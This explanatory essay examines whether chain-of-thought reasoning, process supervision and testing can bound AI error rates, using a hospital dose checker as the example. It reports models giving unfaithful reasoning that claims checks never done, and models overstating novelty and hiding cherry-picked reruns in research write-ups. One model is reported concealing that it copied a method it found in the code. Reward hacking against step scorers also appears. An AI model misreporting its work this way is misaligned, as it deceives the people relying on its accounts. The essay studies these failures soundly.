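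The researchers can't rule out that different wording simply leads a model to recall different facts, without any hidden leaning. In most of the unfaithful pairs, the model did change its facts, for example by giving a film two release dates. But in a median of 18% of pairs, the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The leaning was also partly detectable inside the models before they began to reason. Some of the flagged pairs are noise. When the researchers drew many more responses from the eight models with the lowest rates of unfaithful pairs, only 76% of the pairs still qualified as unfaithful.

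These percentages count only large, systematic contradictions, not the many other ways a model can be wrong. More reasoning didn't always help. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning limit from 1,024 to 64,000 tokens increased its percentage slightly, because it invented grounds for answering some questions that it had previously declined for lack of information.

In the second part of the study, Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam competition and examined whether the solutions that reached the right answer were valid. One problem asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without its reasoning mode, found a solution for n = 1. It then tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which failed, and wrote that "careful examination of the constraints" had ruled out every n from 2 upwards. The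 answer, n = 1, is correct, but the solution contains no such examination. In a separate conversation, the same model labelled the step invalid.

Reasoning models took fewer of these shortcuts than ordinary models from the same developers, but still took some. When problems with a confirmed shortcut were solved again, 65% of the new solutions contained one, compared with 18.8% of solutions in general. Repeated sampling would therefore often produce the same gap in the argument.

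Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is better for discounting an answer than for certifying it. Both halves of their study fit this conclusion. An invalid step is a good reason to reject the argument, even if the answer is right. A chain with no visible faults is much weaker evidence for its answer, unless it is complete enough to prove that answer.

### Finding the steps that mattered

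Even if the reasoning did cause the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which part of it did. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, September 2026) measured this directly. It used the method behind Math-Shepherd's step labels, with 50 continuations from each step, but recorded how often the model reached its original final answer. A step's importance is the change in that share when the step is added. When the original answer is correct, this is the change in the chance of success.

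In one geometry solution, two steps begin with a question about whether there is an error. The first, about the problem setup, had no effect. The second, about the coordinates of a point, uncovered a wrong sign and raised the chance of reaching the model's final answer from about 52% to 94%.

Such steps were rare in the main experiments, which used small Qwen models mostly without their reasoning mode. Fewer than one step in 40 changed the chance by more than ten percentage points. Du and colleagues then asked other language models to pick out these steps by reading the text. Untrained judges did badly. Judges trained for the task did better on solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where 55% to 60% of the 0.5% of steps they rated most important were in fact important. On solutions that ended in a right answer, only 8% to 16% were, although noise in the measurements would have allowed about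 72%. People might do better than these models, but nothing in the study suggests that they would.

Written steps that don't affect a model's chance of answering correctly are a problem for anyone who wants to know where a verdict came from. They are less of a problem for checking whether the verdict is justified, because an argument can need a step that has no such effect. For example, if a model gets 7 × 26 right whether or not it writes 7 × 6 = 42, that line doesn't change its chance of success, but the written calculation would be incomplete without it. The step scores used in process supervision can have the same weakness when they are based on the chance of success, because they can't be used to separate steps the argument needs from steps that add nothing.

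The measure also shows that a hint can make the written reasoning irrelevant to the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small reasoning model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the author of each was in the wrong. At least one step measurably affected the answer in 58% of responses without a hint, but in 15% of responses with one. The model could therefore pass Anthropic's test by mentioning the hint, even if its chain of thought had no measurable effect on the answer.

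### When the model needs the reasoning

The best defence of written reasoning is that these tests mostly use tasks that a model can do without it. When a hint states the answer, the model has nothing to work out and can use the hint without mentioning it. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, the steps have to contain information that the model uses to reach the answer.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (August 2025). It gave three models mathematics problems that they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some of the 131 clues stated the answer outright, while others took several steps to decipher. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, so a model that answered correctly had almost certainly used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues that a model couldn't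 decipher without written reasoning, METR found only three in which the chain plausibly neither showed the main steps nor mentioned the clue.

This result depends on a lenient definition of faithfulness. In one of METR's invented examples, the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". If the model writes that the sum came to it in a dream, the chain still counts as faithful as long as it shows the arithmetic. Under the stricter rule that the chain must mention the clue, the models were not reliably faithful, even with complex clues. METR also had to use a rather unnatural prompt, because the models otherwise tended to ignore the clues.

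The lenient definition suits METR's purpose, which is to detect unwanted behaviour. A second model that read only the problem and the response detected 99.3% of the runs that used a clue, and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. But the definition leaves a serious gap for the dose checker, because a chain could show a correct multiplication by the child's weight and still give a false source for the dose per kilogram.

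Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) support the defence with a different method in *Reasoning Theater*. They trained a small classifier to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity partway through the reasoning, and compared it with a language model that read only the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly test recall, the classifier could predict the answer long before the language model could. The reasoning text continued as if the answer were still open after the internal activity already indicated it. On the harder GPQA questions, DeepSeek-R1's answer became predictable from its internal activity and from its text at almost the same time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the gap shrank by only about half.

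Other recent experiments also indicate that difficulty matters. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, found that models often settle on an answer in a single step, and that cutting off the steps after it shortened chains by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, corrupted a step and found that small models were more likely to follow the error on tasks that were harder for them. When the written reasoning does produce the answer, its mistakes carry over into the answer, so faithfulness alone does not make a chain safer.

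Much of a dose checker's work is recalling a recommended range and doing a short calculation, which is closer to an MMLU question than to a graduate physics problem. The written reasoning is therefore least likely to show how the model reached its verdict in routine cases, which are most of what the hospital would send. The pharmacist can check the verdict without relying on that reasoning by looking up the handbook entry and repeating the calculation.

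A hospital would also struggle to find out how faithful its chosen model's written reasoning is. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI publish some results but measure faithfulness in different ways, and Google DeepMind doesn't regularly include such tests in its safety reports.

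## How reliable are reasoning models now, and how much can testing show?

Even if a hospital can't tell from the written reasoning how its dose checker reached a verdict, it can count how often the verdicts are right. Many tests of language models use hard problems to find out what a model is capable of, and some allow several tries. The hospital instead needs to know whether the checker gets ordinary prescriptions right every time.

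Pass@k is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k tries, and pass^k is the share that it solves in all k. If a model has a 90% chance of solving a task and its tries are independent, it has a 99.99% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries but a 66% chance of succeeding in all four. Current models have found proofs for some open problems. Pass@k suits that work, because one correct proof is enough if a proof checker can confirm it. The dose checker needs pass^k, because a nurse who gets a wrong verdict won't know that another run would have been right.

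The two measures can rank models differently. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) tests models on questions about scientific images, running each of its 161 tasks three times. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were far more consistent. The leader, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, got all three runs right on only 103 tasks, or 64%.

### An exam of easy questions

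Those image tasks are hard, so some inconsistency is unsurprising. In November 2026, Google DeepMind published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tests whether models are consistent on easy ones. It describes 544 prompts that need no specialist knowledge. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and must count those at the front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

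The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed prompt and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models had to answer without web search or code.

Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were correct on 96% to 98% of single attempts, and all five scored 100% on a family version of pass@4. The main measure, family pass^4, is much stricter. As Faisal explains it, a model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, for 16 correct answers in total. By this measure the top five averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon to 92.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

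Lack of ability explains very few of these failures. All 12 representative models that Kelly and colleagues show in detail scored at least 98.5% on family pass@4. The difference between the two family measures, which they call the Family Reliability Gap, ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points across the 18 models.

The researchers sampled each prompt six times, although the score, pass^4, needs only four attempts. The usual way to estimate pass^4 from six samples is to calculate the fraction of the 15 possible sets of four in which every answer is correct. If one of the six answers is wrong, only five of the 15 sets exclude it. A single error would therefore cut a prompt's score from 1 to one third, which makes the measure very sensitive to rare errors.

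People make mistakes on these questions too. At least three of four human raters answered each seed prompt in the final exam correctly, but Faisal reports that the raters averaged only 90.8% on a single attempt. The best models scored higher. The exam therefore shows that models are unreliable on questions most people can answer, but not that they are less reliable than people. Comparing their reliability would require the same person to answer all four prompts in a family four times, which would be tedious and would let the person remember earlier answers.

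### Errors in a few families

A score of 92.4% looks like a steep fall from Astra's 97.8% on single tries, but it is much higher than independent errors would produce. If every answer had the same, independent 97.8% chance of being right, the chance of 16 right answers would be

0.978^16 ≈ 70%.

If errors were independent, the top five would have family scores between 52% (at 96% accuracy) and 72% (at 98%). Their actual average was 85.8%.

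The difference arises because the errors cluster. Astra gave six answers to each of 544 prompts, and about 72 of the 3,264 answers were wrong. If errors at this rate had been scattered at random, Astra would have lost about 41 of the 136 families, but it lost the equivalent of about ten. Astra was therefore right almost every time on most families, and its errors came from a few families on which it was much less reliable than its average suggests.

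The errors probably affected several variants within a family, too. Errors would be most concentrated if Astra always failed certain prompts and never failed the others. An error rate of 2.2% would then mean 12 bad prompts. If each were in a different family, Astra would lose 12 families, or 8.8% of the total, and any less concentrated pattern would raise that figure. Astra lost only 7.6%, so it must have failed on more than one prompt in at least some families. The margin is only one or two families, but it suggests that the weakness lies in certain kinds of question and not only in the wording of single prompts.

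Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy can still fail most multi-step tasks, because the small error rate compounds. At 97% accuracy per step, a model would fail more than half of 23-step tasks if errors were independent and it never repaired them. But errors cluster in certain types of steps, so the model may complete much longer tasks made up of steps it handles well, while even a short task may fail often if it includes one step of a type the model handles badly.

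### Images and extra reasoning

Most of the failures involved images, with errors in visual perception accounting for 73% of all wrong answers. Rojas reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of wrong answers, and miscounted objects another 23%. The exam has more image prompts (316) than text prompts (228), but that explains only part of the imbalance. Assuming that the perception errors all came from image prompts and the others all came from text prompts, wrong answers were about twice as common per image prompt as per text prompt.

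Kelly and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the models did before answering. More reasoning helped on text and symbolic tasks, such as manipulating symbols by a fixed rule, but helped far less on visual ones. This fits the earlier explanation that written steps help by storing intermediate results. If the model has misread the colour of a letter, the later steps build on the wrong colour, and adding more steps won't necessarily make it check the image again.

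Inspecting the image again doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In its test with scientific images, Artificial Analysis gave models tools for inspecting the image and running code. Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored almost the same (60% versus 59%). This is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model at several levels of effort, because two models can differ in many other ways.

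A dose checker would avoid most of these visual errors if it read typed records, but not if it read photographs of handwritten charts or drug labels. In that case, choosing a higher reasoning setting might do little to help.

### How the researchers chose the questions

These scores don't estimate how often a model fails on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. They first used social media posts showing elementary errors by new models to define the skills to test. They then wrote new seed prompts and ran each one four times on five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They kept a seed only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. A seed also had to be simple to explain, easy for a person to solve, and surprising for a leading model to fail.

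The filter strongly favours questions that models often get wrong. If every model has a 1% chance of error on a question, 20 answers will include at least one wrong answer, and so keep the question in the exam, only about 18% of the time. With a 20% chance of error, the question would be kept 99% of the time. The filter excludes all questions that models never get wrong, which may be the great majority of easy questions. Astra's 2.2% error rate is therefore probably well above its error rate on easy questions in general, but nobody can work out how far above from the exam alone.

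This choice suits the exam's purpose, since a test that every model passes can't show which models are more reliable. Google is continuing the selection by offering $50,000 in prizes, until December 15, to people who submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong, and winning entries may shape later versions of the exam. If they do, a lower score on a later version won't necessarily mean that models have become worse.

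### Research without an answer key

Every question in the exam has a short answer that a program or a person can mark. Reliability is much harder to measure on open-ended work, where the main evidence of success may be the model's own account of what it did.

In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI tested whether two models could invent a better training method (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours each on graphics processors, the chips used to train models, and compared their methods with a recent one that people had devised and neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for its slower training. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

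The write-ups gave a better impression. Both models had repeated almost identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance. If the results have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. Transcripts show that both models recognised the problem and went ahead anyway, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also overstated how novel their methods were.

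A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, did best, but it had probably learned about the human method in training. It based its own method on a partial copy, searched for the original by name in the code it was given, and didn't mention this in its account.

This was a single task, so it can't show how often models misreport their work. The researchers had to check every claim themselves, and each attempt used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, so measuring an error rate for such work would take a lot of time and money. A pharmacist can check a dose in about a minute, which makes the dose checker a much better candidate for a large test.

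### What a perfect score can establish

Suppose the hospital runs that test and finds no errors. The error rate could still be above zero, since a checker that is wrong once in 1,000 prescriptions will often get through a test of 500. If the true error rate is p and the n trials are independent, the chance of a perfect score is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

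(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true error rate were above the bound, more than 95% of such tests would produce at least one failure. The approximation, known as the rule of three, slightly overstates the bound for small tests. For the nine paediatric dosing questions mentioned earlier, it gives 33%, whereas the exact bound is 28%. With 30 or more trials, the two differ by less than half a percentage point.

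A model that answered 544 independent prompts without a mistake would have a bound of about 0.55%. A perfect score on Humanity's First Exam would not justify a bound that low, because the prompts in a family resemble one another and a model that handles one may well handle all four. Rojas notes that DeepMind accounts for this by resampling whole families when it calculates margins of error. In the extreme case, where the four prompts always succeed or fail together, a perfect score would count as 136 trials and the bound would be 2.2%. Running each prompt more often gives a better estimate of the model's consistency on these prompts but adds little information about new ones.

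The next table shows how large a test the hospital would need. The last column assumes that it handles 1,000 prescriptions a day and that someone checks every verdict.

| Error rate to rule out, at 95% confidence | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure | Time needed with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | under 8 hours |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,740 | 3 days |
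| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 30 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 4.74 million | 8.2 years |

A hospital could easily run the tests in the first two rows, but not the one in the last row. Apart from the waiting time, checking three million verdicts at a minute each would take one pharmacist 50,000 hours, or more than 25 years of full-time work. The test would also have to allow for the pharmacist's own mistakes. If the pharmacist overlooked one wrong verdict in five, the test would need 3.75 million trials without a detected failure instead of three million.

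A good checker may also fail the test. If its true error rate were exactly one in a million, it would have only a 5% chance of getting through three million trials without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, it would need a true error rate of about one in 28 million. Anyone who wants to demonstrate a low error rate by testing therefore needs a system whose true error rate is much lower than the one claimed.

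### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Engineers faced this problem when aircraft began to depend on software. The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to separate trials. To support a claim of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours, the target in aviation, a manufacturer would need three billion hours of operation without such a failure. That is about 342,000 years for a single system running continuously, or 34 years for 10,000 systems.

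In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli concluded that such software's reliability can't feasibly be quantified. They also examined two ways to avoid the excessive testing it would require. One was reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers find and fix faults. They found that these models don't remove the need for that testing.

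The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions outvote a faulty one. If two versions each fail independently once in 30,000 runs, they will fail together only about once in 900 million runs. Thirty thousand runs is a practical number to test. But the calculation assumes independence, and Butler and Finelli argue that no experiment can justify that assumption at such low failure rates. Checking it directly means looking for joint failures, which takes about as many runs as testing the whole system. Voting among language models has the same weakness, and the models' errors are already known to be correlated.

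In the same year, Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different route in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They asked what a person should believe about the future after seeing a program run without failure. If the person begins by treating every failure rate as equally plausible, then after t hours without a failure, the chance of another s hours without one is

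t / (t + s).

When s equals t, the chance is one half, so a dose checker that has gone a year without a mistake would have an even chance of going a second year without one. The hospital would need 99 years without a mistake to be 99% sure of another. A person who starts with good reasons to think the program is reliable can be more confident, but much of that confidence comes from those reasons rather than from the test.

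These papers are about conventional software, but the arithmetic depends only on counting failures, so it applies equally to a language model. It also leaves room for more modest claims. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the levels of reliability that people can claim with scientific justification as "relatively modest". Ashmore (2014), of Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, shows in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Ashmore adds that where they can, engineers who merely follow a standard that doesn't require a number may miss chances to reduce risk. The same could be said of a hospital that needs an error rate below one in 1,000 and has the staff to check 3,000 verdicts.

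### When the inputs or the model change

An error bound from testing applies only to the system tested and the source of the test cases. Suppose the hospital checks 3,000 verdicts and finds no errors, which gives a bound of 0.1%. Suppose also that one prescription in 1,000 is for a premature infant, and that the checker misjudges half of these but makes no other errors. The test would contain about three such prescriptions, and there is a better than one in five chance that the checker would get them all right. Its overall error rate would be 0.05%, which is within the bound, even though it is wrong on half the prescriptions for premature infants.

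The hospital then opens a neonatal ward, and premature infants soon account for one prescription in ten. The checker is as good as before on every patient, but its overall error rate is now at least 5%, or 50 times the bound. The hospital could not have seen from the score that the test contained almost no information about these patients. It would have to test again with prescriptions from the new ward.

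A test also stops being informative if the model has learned the answers, so DeepMind keeps 432 of its exam's 544 prompts private. If developers had trained a model on the exam, a perfect score would reflect its memory of those prompts and would not support any bound on its reliability on new ones.

Changing the model matters more than changing the patients, because the hospital then has no trials of the system it is using. An update may fix every known error and introduce others on cases that used to go well. Smaller changes, such as a new prompt, a different temperature or less reasoning per question, can also alter the answers, even if the vendor hasn't changed the model's parameters.

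The hospital can reuse some of the evidence from the old version by running both versions on the same new prescriptions. If the only verdicts are "acceptable" and "not acceptable", the new version can be wrong only where the old one was wrong or where the two disagree. Its error rate is therefore at most the old error rate plus the rate of disagreement. If the versions agreed on all 3,000 prescriptions, the bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, with confidence of at least 90% instead of 95%, and no pharmacist would have to check the verdicts. This works only if the patient population has not changed and the old bound was sound. The new bound is useful only if the versions almost never disagree.

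Vendors replace their models faster than testers can collect strong evidence about them. Kelly and colleagues chose their seed prompts in May and June 2026 with a panel that included GPT-5.5. By November, the OpenAI model at the top of their results was GPT-6.2 Astra. A hospital that had begun the eight-year test with GPT-5.5 would have been less than six months into it.

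## Why do these methods not put a limit on the error rate?

A bound from testing applies only to the model tested. A limit that followed from the method itself would be far more useful. If chain-of-thought prompting or process-supervised reinforcement learning ensured at most one wrong verdict in 10,000, the assurance would carry over to every new model that used it. The argument that neither method can do this has four premises:

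1. A prompt makes some texts more likely and others less likely, but it rules out no wrong answer.
2. Training raises the average reward on the training problems, and that fixes nothing about any single input.
3. The model that scores the steps makes mistakes of its own.
4. For many tasks, people have no agreed definition of a correct step.

The weak conclusion is that, on their own, the two methods don't put a limit on the error rate. If only this is true, a hospital that uses them in a dose checker can still get a limit by adding something else. The strong conclusion is that no system that uses them can have such a limit, in which case the hospital should stop looking for one.

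### Who makes the argument

Most of it comes from advocates of formal verification, which uses programs to prove that reasoning or software meets an exact specification. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning*, put the first premise into symbols. For a question x, a chain z made of steps s₁ to s_n, and an answer y, the probability that the model writes both the chain and the answer is

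P(y | z, x) × P(s₁ | x) × P(s₂ | s₁, x) × … × P(s_n | s₁ … s_(n−1), x).

No term in this product depends on whether a step is valid, so making the product larger doesn't guarantee valid reasoning. Cao and colleagues also checked chains of thought with formal tools, which disproved 39.3% of the steps in chains with right answers and 52.4% of those in chains with wrong answers. Some of those steps may have failed because they were mistranslated into formal logic, so the true rates of bad reasoning are probably lower.

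*Safe* (2025), which uses Lean to check each step, states the third premise explicitly: methods that rely on a language model to verify reasoning "do not provide guarantees of correctness". *Lean4*, a trade-press article in VentureBeat, is blunter and asks why developers add "reinforcement tweaks" when they could have the AI prove its statements.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper and the best-known call for guarantees, proposes that a safety-critical AI system come with a mathematical model of its surroundings, a precise specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier. The verifier would prove either that the system meets the specification or that the chance of it failing to do so is below some limit. The paper's criticism of current practice is that testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures) can miss serious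 faults. This applies to the two methods here only indirectly, in that the evidence that they work consists of test results.

Dalrymple and colleagues also say that their approach does not depend on how developers produced the AI at its core. If the verifier can establish that the output meets the specification, the guarantee holds even if nobody can interpret the system. A model that reasons in steps and learned from step scores could therefore be part of a guaranteed system, so their work does not support the strong conclusion that using such a model rules out a guarantee.

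### Prompts and probabilities

The first premise is true of any model that samples tokens from the full softmax distribution, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero. Developers can block tokens outright, for example by letting the dose checker write only "acceptable" or "not acceptable", but for every prescription, one of the two verdicts it can still write is wrong.

The premise does not rule out a limit on the error rate, because a limit requires wrong answers to be rare, not impossible. In the earlier dosing example, the score for "5" was two points above the score for "50", and the wrong dose had a probability of 12%. If a better prompt widened the gap to ten points, the probability would fall to about 1 in 22,000. A hospital that knew the gap was at least ten points for every prescription would therefore have a limit on the error rate.

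Telling a model to think step by step raises its accuracy on some tasks and lowers it on others. Nobody knows how to work out the change from the prompt, so the hospital has to run the model and rely on test results again.

### Averages and single inputs

The dose checker can have a good average and still get every case in one group wrong, as with the premature infants. The average reward is the same whether the errors are concentrated or spread evenly, so training does not favor spreading them.

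An average does limit how common bad cases can be, so the second premise still goes slightly too far. If the average error is 0.1%, then no more than 1% of the problems can have an error rate of 10% or higher, since any more would push the average above 0.1%. But the average doesn't show which problems those are. The limit also applies only to the training problems, and extending it to new prescriptions takes a statistical argument that the training method doesn't provide.

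Even ideal training can leave high error rates on particular inputs. Suppose developers use the usual penalty of β times the drift from the reference copy, the reward is always correct (1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one), and training finds the optimum. On each problem, the odds of a right answer are then e^(1/β) times what they were in the reference copy. With β at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. If the reference copy got a problem right half the time, the trained model gets it wrong about once in 22,000 attempts. But if the reference copy got it right once in a million attempts, the trained model still gets it wrong 98% of the time.

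A smaller β makes the factor extremely large, which in theory eliminates the second problem, but in practice the update would have almost no right answers to reinforce on it.

### Fallible judges

There is plenty of evidence for the third premise. You, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains*, tested several methods of finding unsound steps on four benchmarks. Their own method, ARES, did best, with an average macro-F1 of 72.1%. (This score combines how many of the steps in each class a method finds with how often it is right when it assigns that class, and 100% is perfect.)

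The "guarantees" in their title are a good example of how much depends on what a guarantee is about. ARES judges each step using only the earlier claims it has accepted so far. A second model, the entailment model, estimates how strongly those claims support the step. Because acceptance is partly random, ARES repeats the process N times and averages the results. For a chain of m steps, every average is within ε of its true value with probability at least 1 − δ if

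N ≥ ln(2m/δ) / (2ε²).

For ten steps, an ε of 0.1 and a δ of 5%, 300 repetitions are enough. But the "true value" here is the score the entailment model would produce with unlimited repetitions, whether or not the step is sound. On one benchmark, ARES had an F1 score of 0.708 with GPT-4o mini as the entailment model and 0.498, which is close to guessing, with a small Qwen model, yet the theorem holds equally for both. It also assumes that the chain's starting facts are correct, so a wrong weight in the patient's record would go unnoticed.

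Supervising one probabilistic system with another can put a limit on the error rate, provided that someone can establish how often each one fails. Suppose that at most 5% of a dose checker's verdicts are wrong and that a second system misses at most one in 50 of those wrong verdicts. Then at most 0.1% of all verdicts are both wrong and accepted. *FormalJudge* (2026) therefore goes too far when it calls such supervision a "fundamental epistemological flaw".

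The second rate is harder to establish. Dalrymple and colleagues, like Butler and Finelli, point out that the failure rates of redundant components can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. A step scorer trained on text similar to the model's may miss the errors the model tends to make. Training the model on the scores makes this worse, because reward hacking steers the model towards errors the scorer misses.

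Because the judges can be wrong, any bound on the error rate holds only under certain conditions. *VeriBound* (2026) proves a bound on a step scorer's expected error on new tasks under stated assumptions, and *Verify to Amplify* (2026) proves that, under a given condition, a learned verifier makes a weak model's reasoning substantially more accurate.

### Tasks without a correct step

There is no error rate to limit if people can't agree on what counts as an error. You et al. note that even the size of a step depends on the field and can range from one sentence to an entire proof. Dalrymple et al. have the same problem with "harm", because people disagree about whether borderline cases count as harm.

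The fourth premise is sound, but it counts against formal verification as much as against step rewards. *FormalJudge* acknowledges that translating requirements from ordinary language into formal specifications is undecidable in general, meaning no program can do it correctly in every case. In *ReasonOps*, Rashid (2026) argues that benchmark performance can't guarantee valid reasoning, but concedes that a formally correct result may not preserve the intended meaning.

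In Rashid's own example, a car travelling at 60 km/h on a wet road is required to stop safely when it detects an obstacle within 30 metres. Taken literally, this includes an obstacle five metres ahead, and no car can stop from that speed in five metres. The system nevertheless verifies that braking is safe, so it must have proved a narrower statement than the requirement.

Miranda (2026) gives a reasonable answer to this in *Asking the Right Question*. The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to hundreds of pages, but the theorem is short. If Lean checks the proof, a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the theorem. Miranda still warns that a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof. The fourth premise is little obstacle for the dose checker, because its statement could be as short as "the dose is within the range in this handbook entry", but it is a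 serious obstacle for a system that gives general medical advice.

All four premises support the weak conclusion, with the qualifications above, but none supports the strong one. Each concerns something that prompting, training or scoring fails to supply, and a hospital can add what is missing. For example, the separate program that checks each dose against the handbook works equally well however developers prompted or trained the model.

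The check has to be outside the model's control. In Cao and colleagues' system, the model writes formal versions of its own steps, a solver runs them, and the model then decides how to continue. In a preliminary experiment on 500 logic problems, formal checks raised the number of right answers from 219 to 291. This is a large gain, but 209 answers were still wrong, and nothing in the method limits that number.

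### A world built to contradict the model

The strong conclusion needs a proof that covers every possible system, and *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) is often thought to provide one. The paper treats a language model as a computable function from input texts to output texts, and the truth as another computable function that gives exactly one right output for each input. In this setup, a model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it differs from the truth on at least one input.

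The proof is a diagonal argument, a technique Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts by listing all the models and all the questions. The next table shows three of each.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model B | no | **no** | yes |
| Model C | yes | yes | **yes** |
| "Truth" | no | yes | no |

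The bottom row is the opposite of the bold diagonal, so every model is wrong at least once. The same construction works for an infinite list of models, as long as a program can generate the list. To get infinitely many errors, Xu and colleagues define the correct answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all models up to that point in the list. Model A is then wrong on every question, Model B on every question from the second onwards, and so on. They conclude that no computable model can avoid hallucinating, and they list chain-of-thought prompting among the methods that can't eliminate the problem. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) repeats this conclusion and calls hallucination an innate limitation.

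The proof correctly shows that for every model there is some truth it gets wrong, but that truth is chosen after the model's answers are known. In practice, the right answers are set independently of the model, as when a dose checker is compared with a paediatric dosing handbook. The same proof also covers a program that adds whole numbers perfectly, since that program is always wrong if the right answer is defined as the sum plus one, so the theorem can't show that language models are especially unreliable.

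Xu and colleagues have firmer results about fixed problems, which aren't constructed to make a particular model fail. Listing every string of n letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least 2^n steps, so a model whose computing time grows only polynomially must fail once n is large enough. But the list already has over a trillion entries at n = 40, and the result doesn't imply any errors on short calculations. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their work doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model is computationally able to solve, which include nearly everything a dose checker does.

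They also say that their general theorem doesn't apply to models with external knowledge or tools, so they don't extend the strong conclusion to whole systems. But they claim, as a direct corollary, that language models without external aids can't be used automatically in any safety-critical decision. This doesn't follow, because the theorem shows that the model errs in some possible world, while the hospital needs to know whether it errs in the actual one.

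### Infinitely many errors, almost never

Eliminating errors is also a different goal from limiting them. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the theorem and show that it is compatible with an error rate arbitrarily close to zero. For example, if the possible questions arrive with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, a model that answers only the first twenty correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is less than one in a million.

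Their positive theorem's only assumption about the truth is that every question has at least one acceptable answer. If the training examples are correct and come from the same distribution as the questions in use, enough of them can bring the probability of error below any chosen level. The proof uses an algorithm called Rote Memorizer, which stores the answers to short questions and returns an empty text for everything else.

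This shows that infinitely many errors don't rule out a bound on the error rate, but it doesn't give a hospital a bound it could use. The number of examples the proof requires grows exponentially with the length of the questions, and exceeds 10^30 for questions of 20 characters in a 27-character alphabet. Suzuki and colleagues also show that no algorithm can do much better without further assumptions, so a usable bound has to assume something about the task.

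### Calibration and guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, prove a more informative result, because it puts a number on the errors. It concerns base models, which have been through only the first stage of training, on a large body of text. They compare writing a valid answer with the easier task of recognising one. Take a test set that is half valid texts and half random errors, and classify a text as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. If this classifier is wrong at a rate of c, the base model's own error rate is at least

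2c − V/E − δ.

V is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. A model is well calibrated if the things it gives a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. If c is 10%, valid texts are rare among the possibilities, and calibration is good, then the base model must make errors at least about 20% of the time.

For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the error rate depends on the share that appear only once in the training data. If 20% do, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact theorem subtracts (35 + 6 ln N)/√N from this minimum, where N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples, the subtraction is about 1.5 percentage points. With 10,000, it is about 90 points, so the theorem no longer implies any errors.

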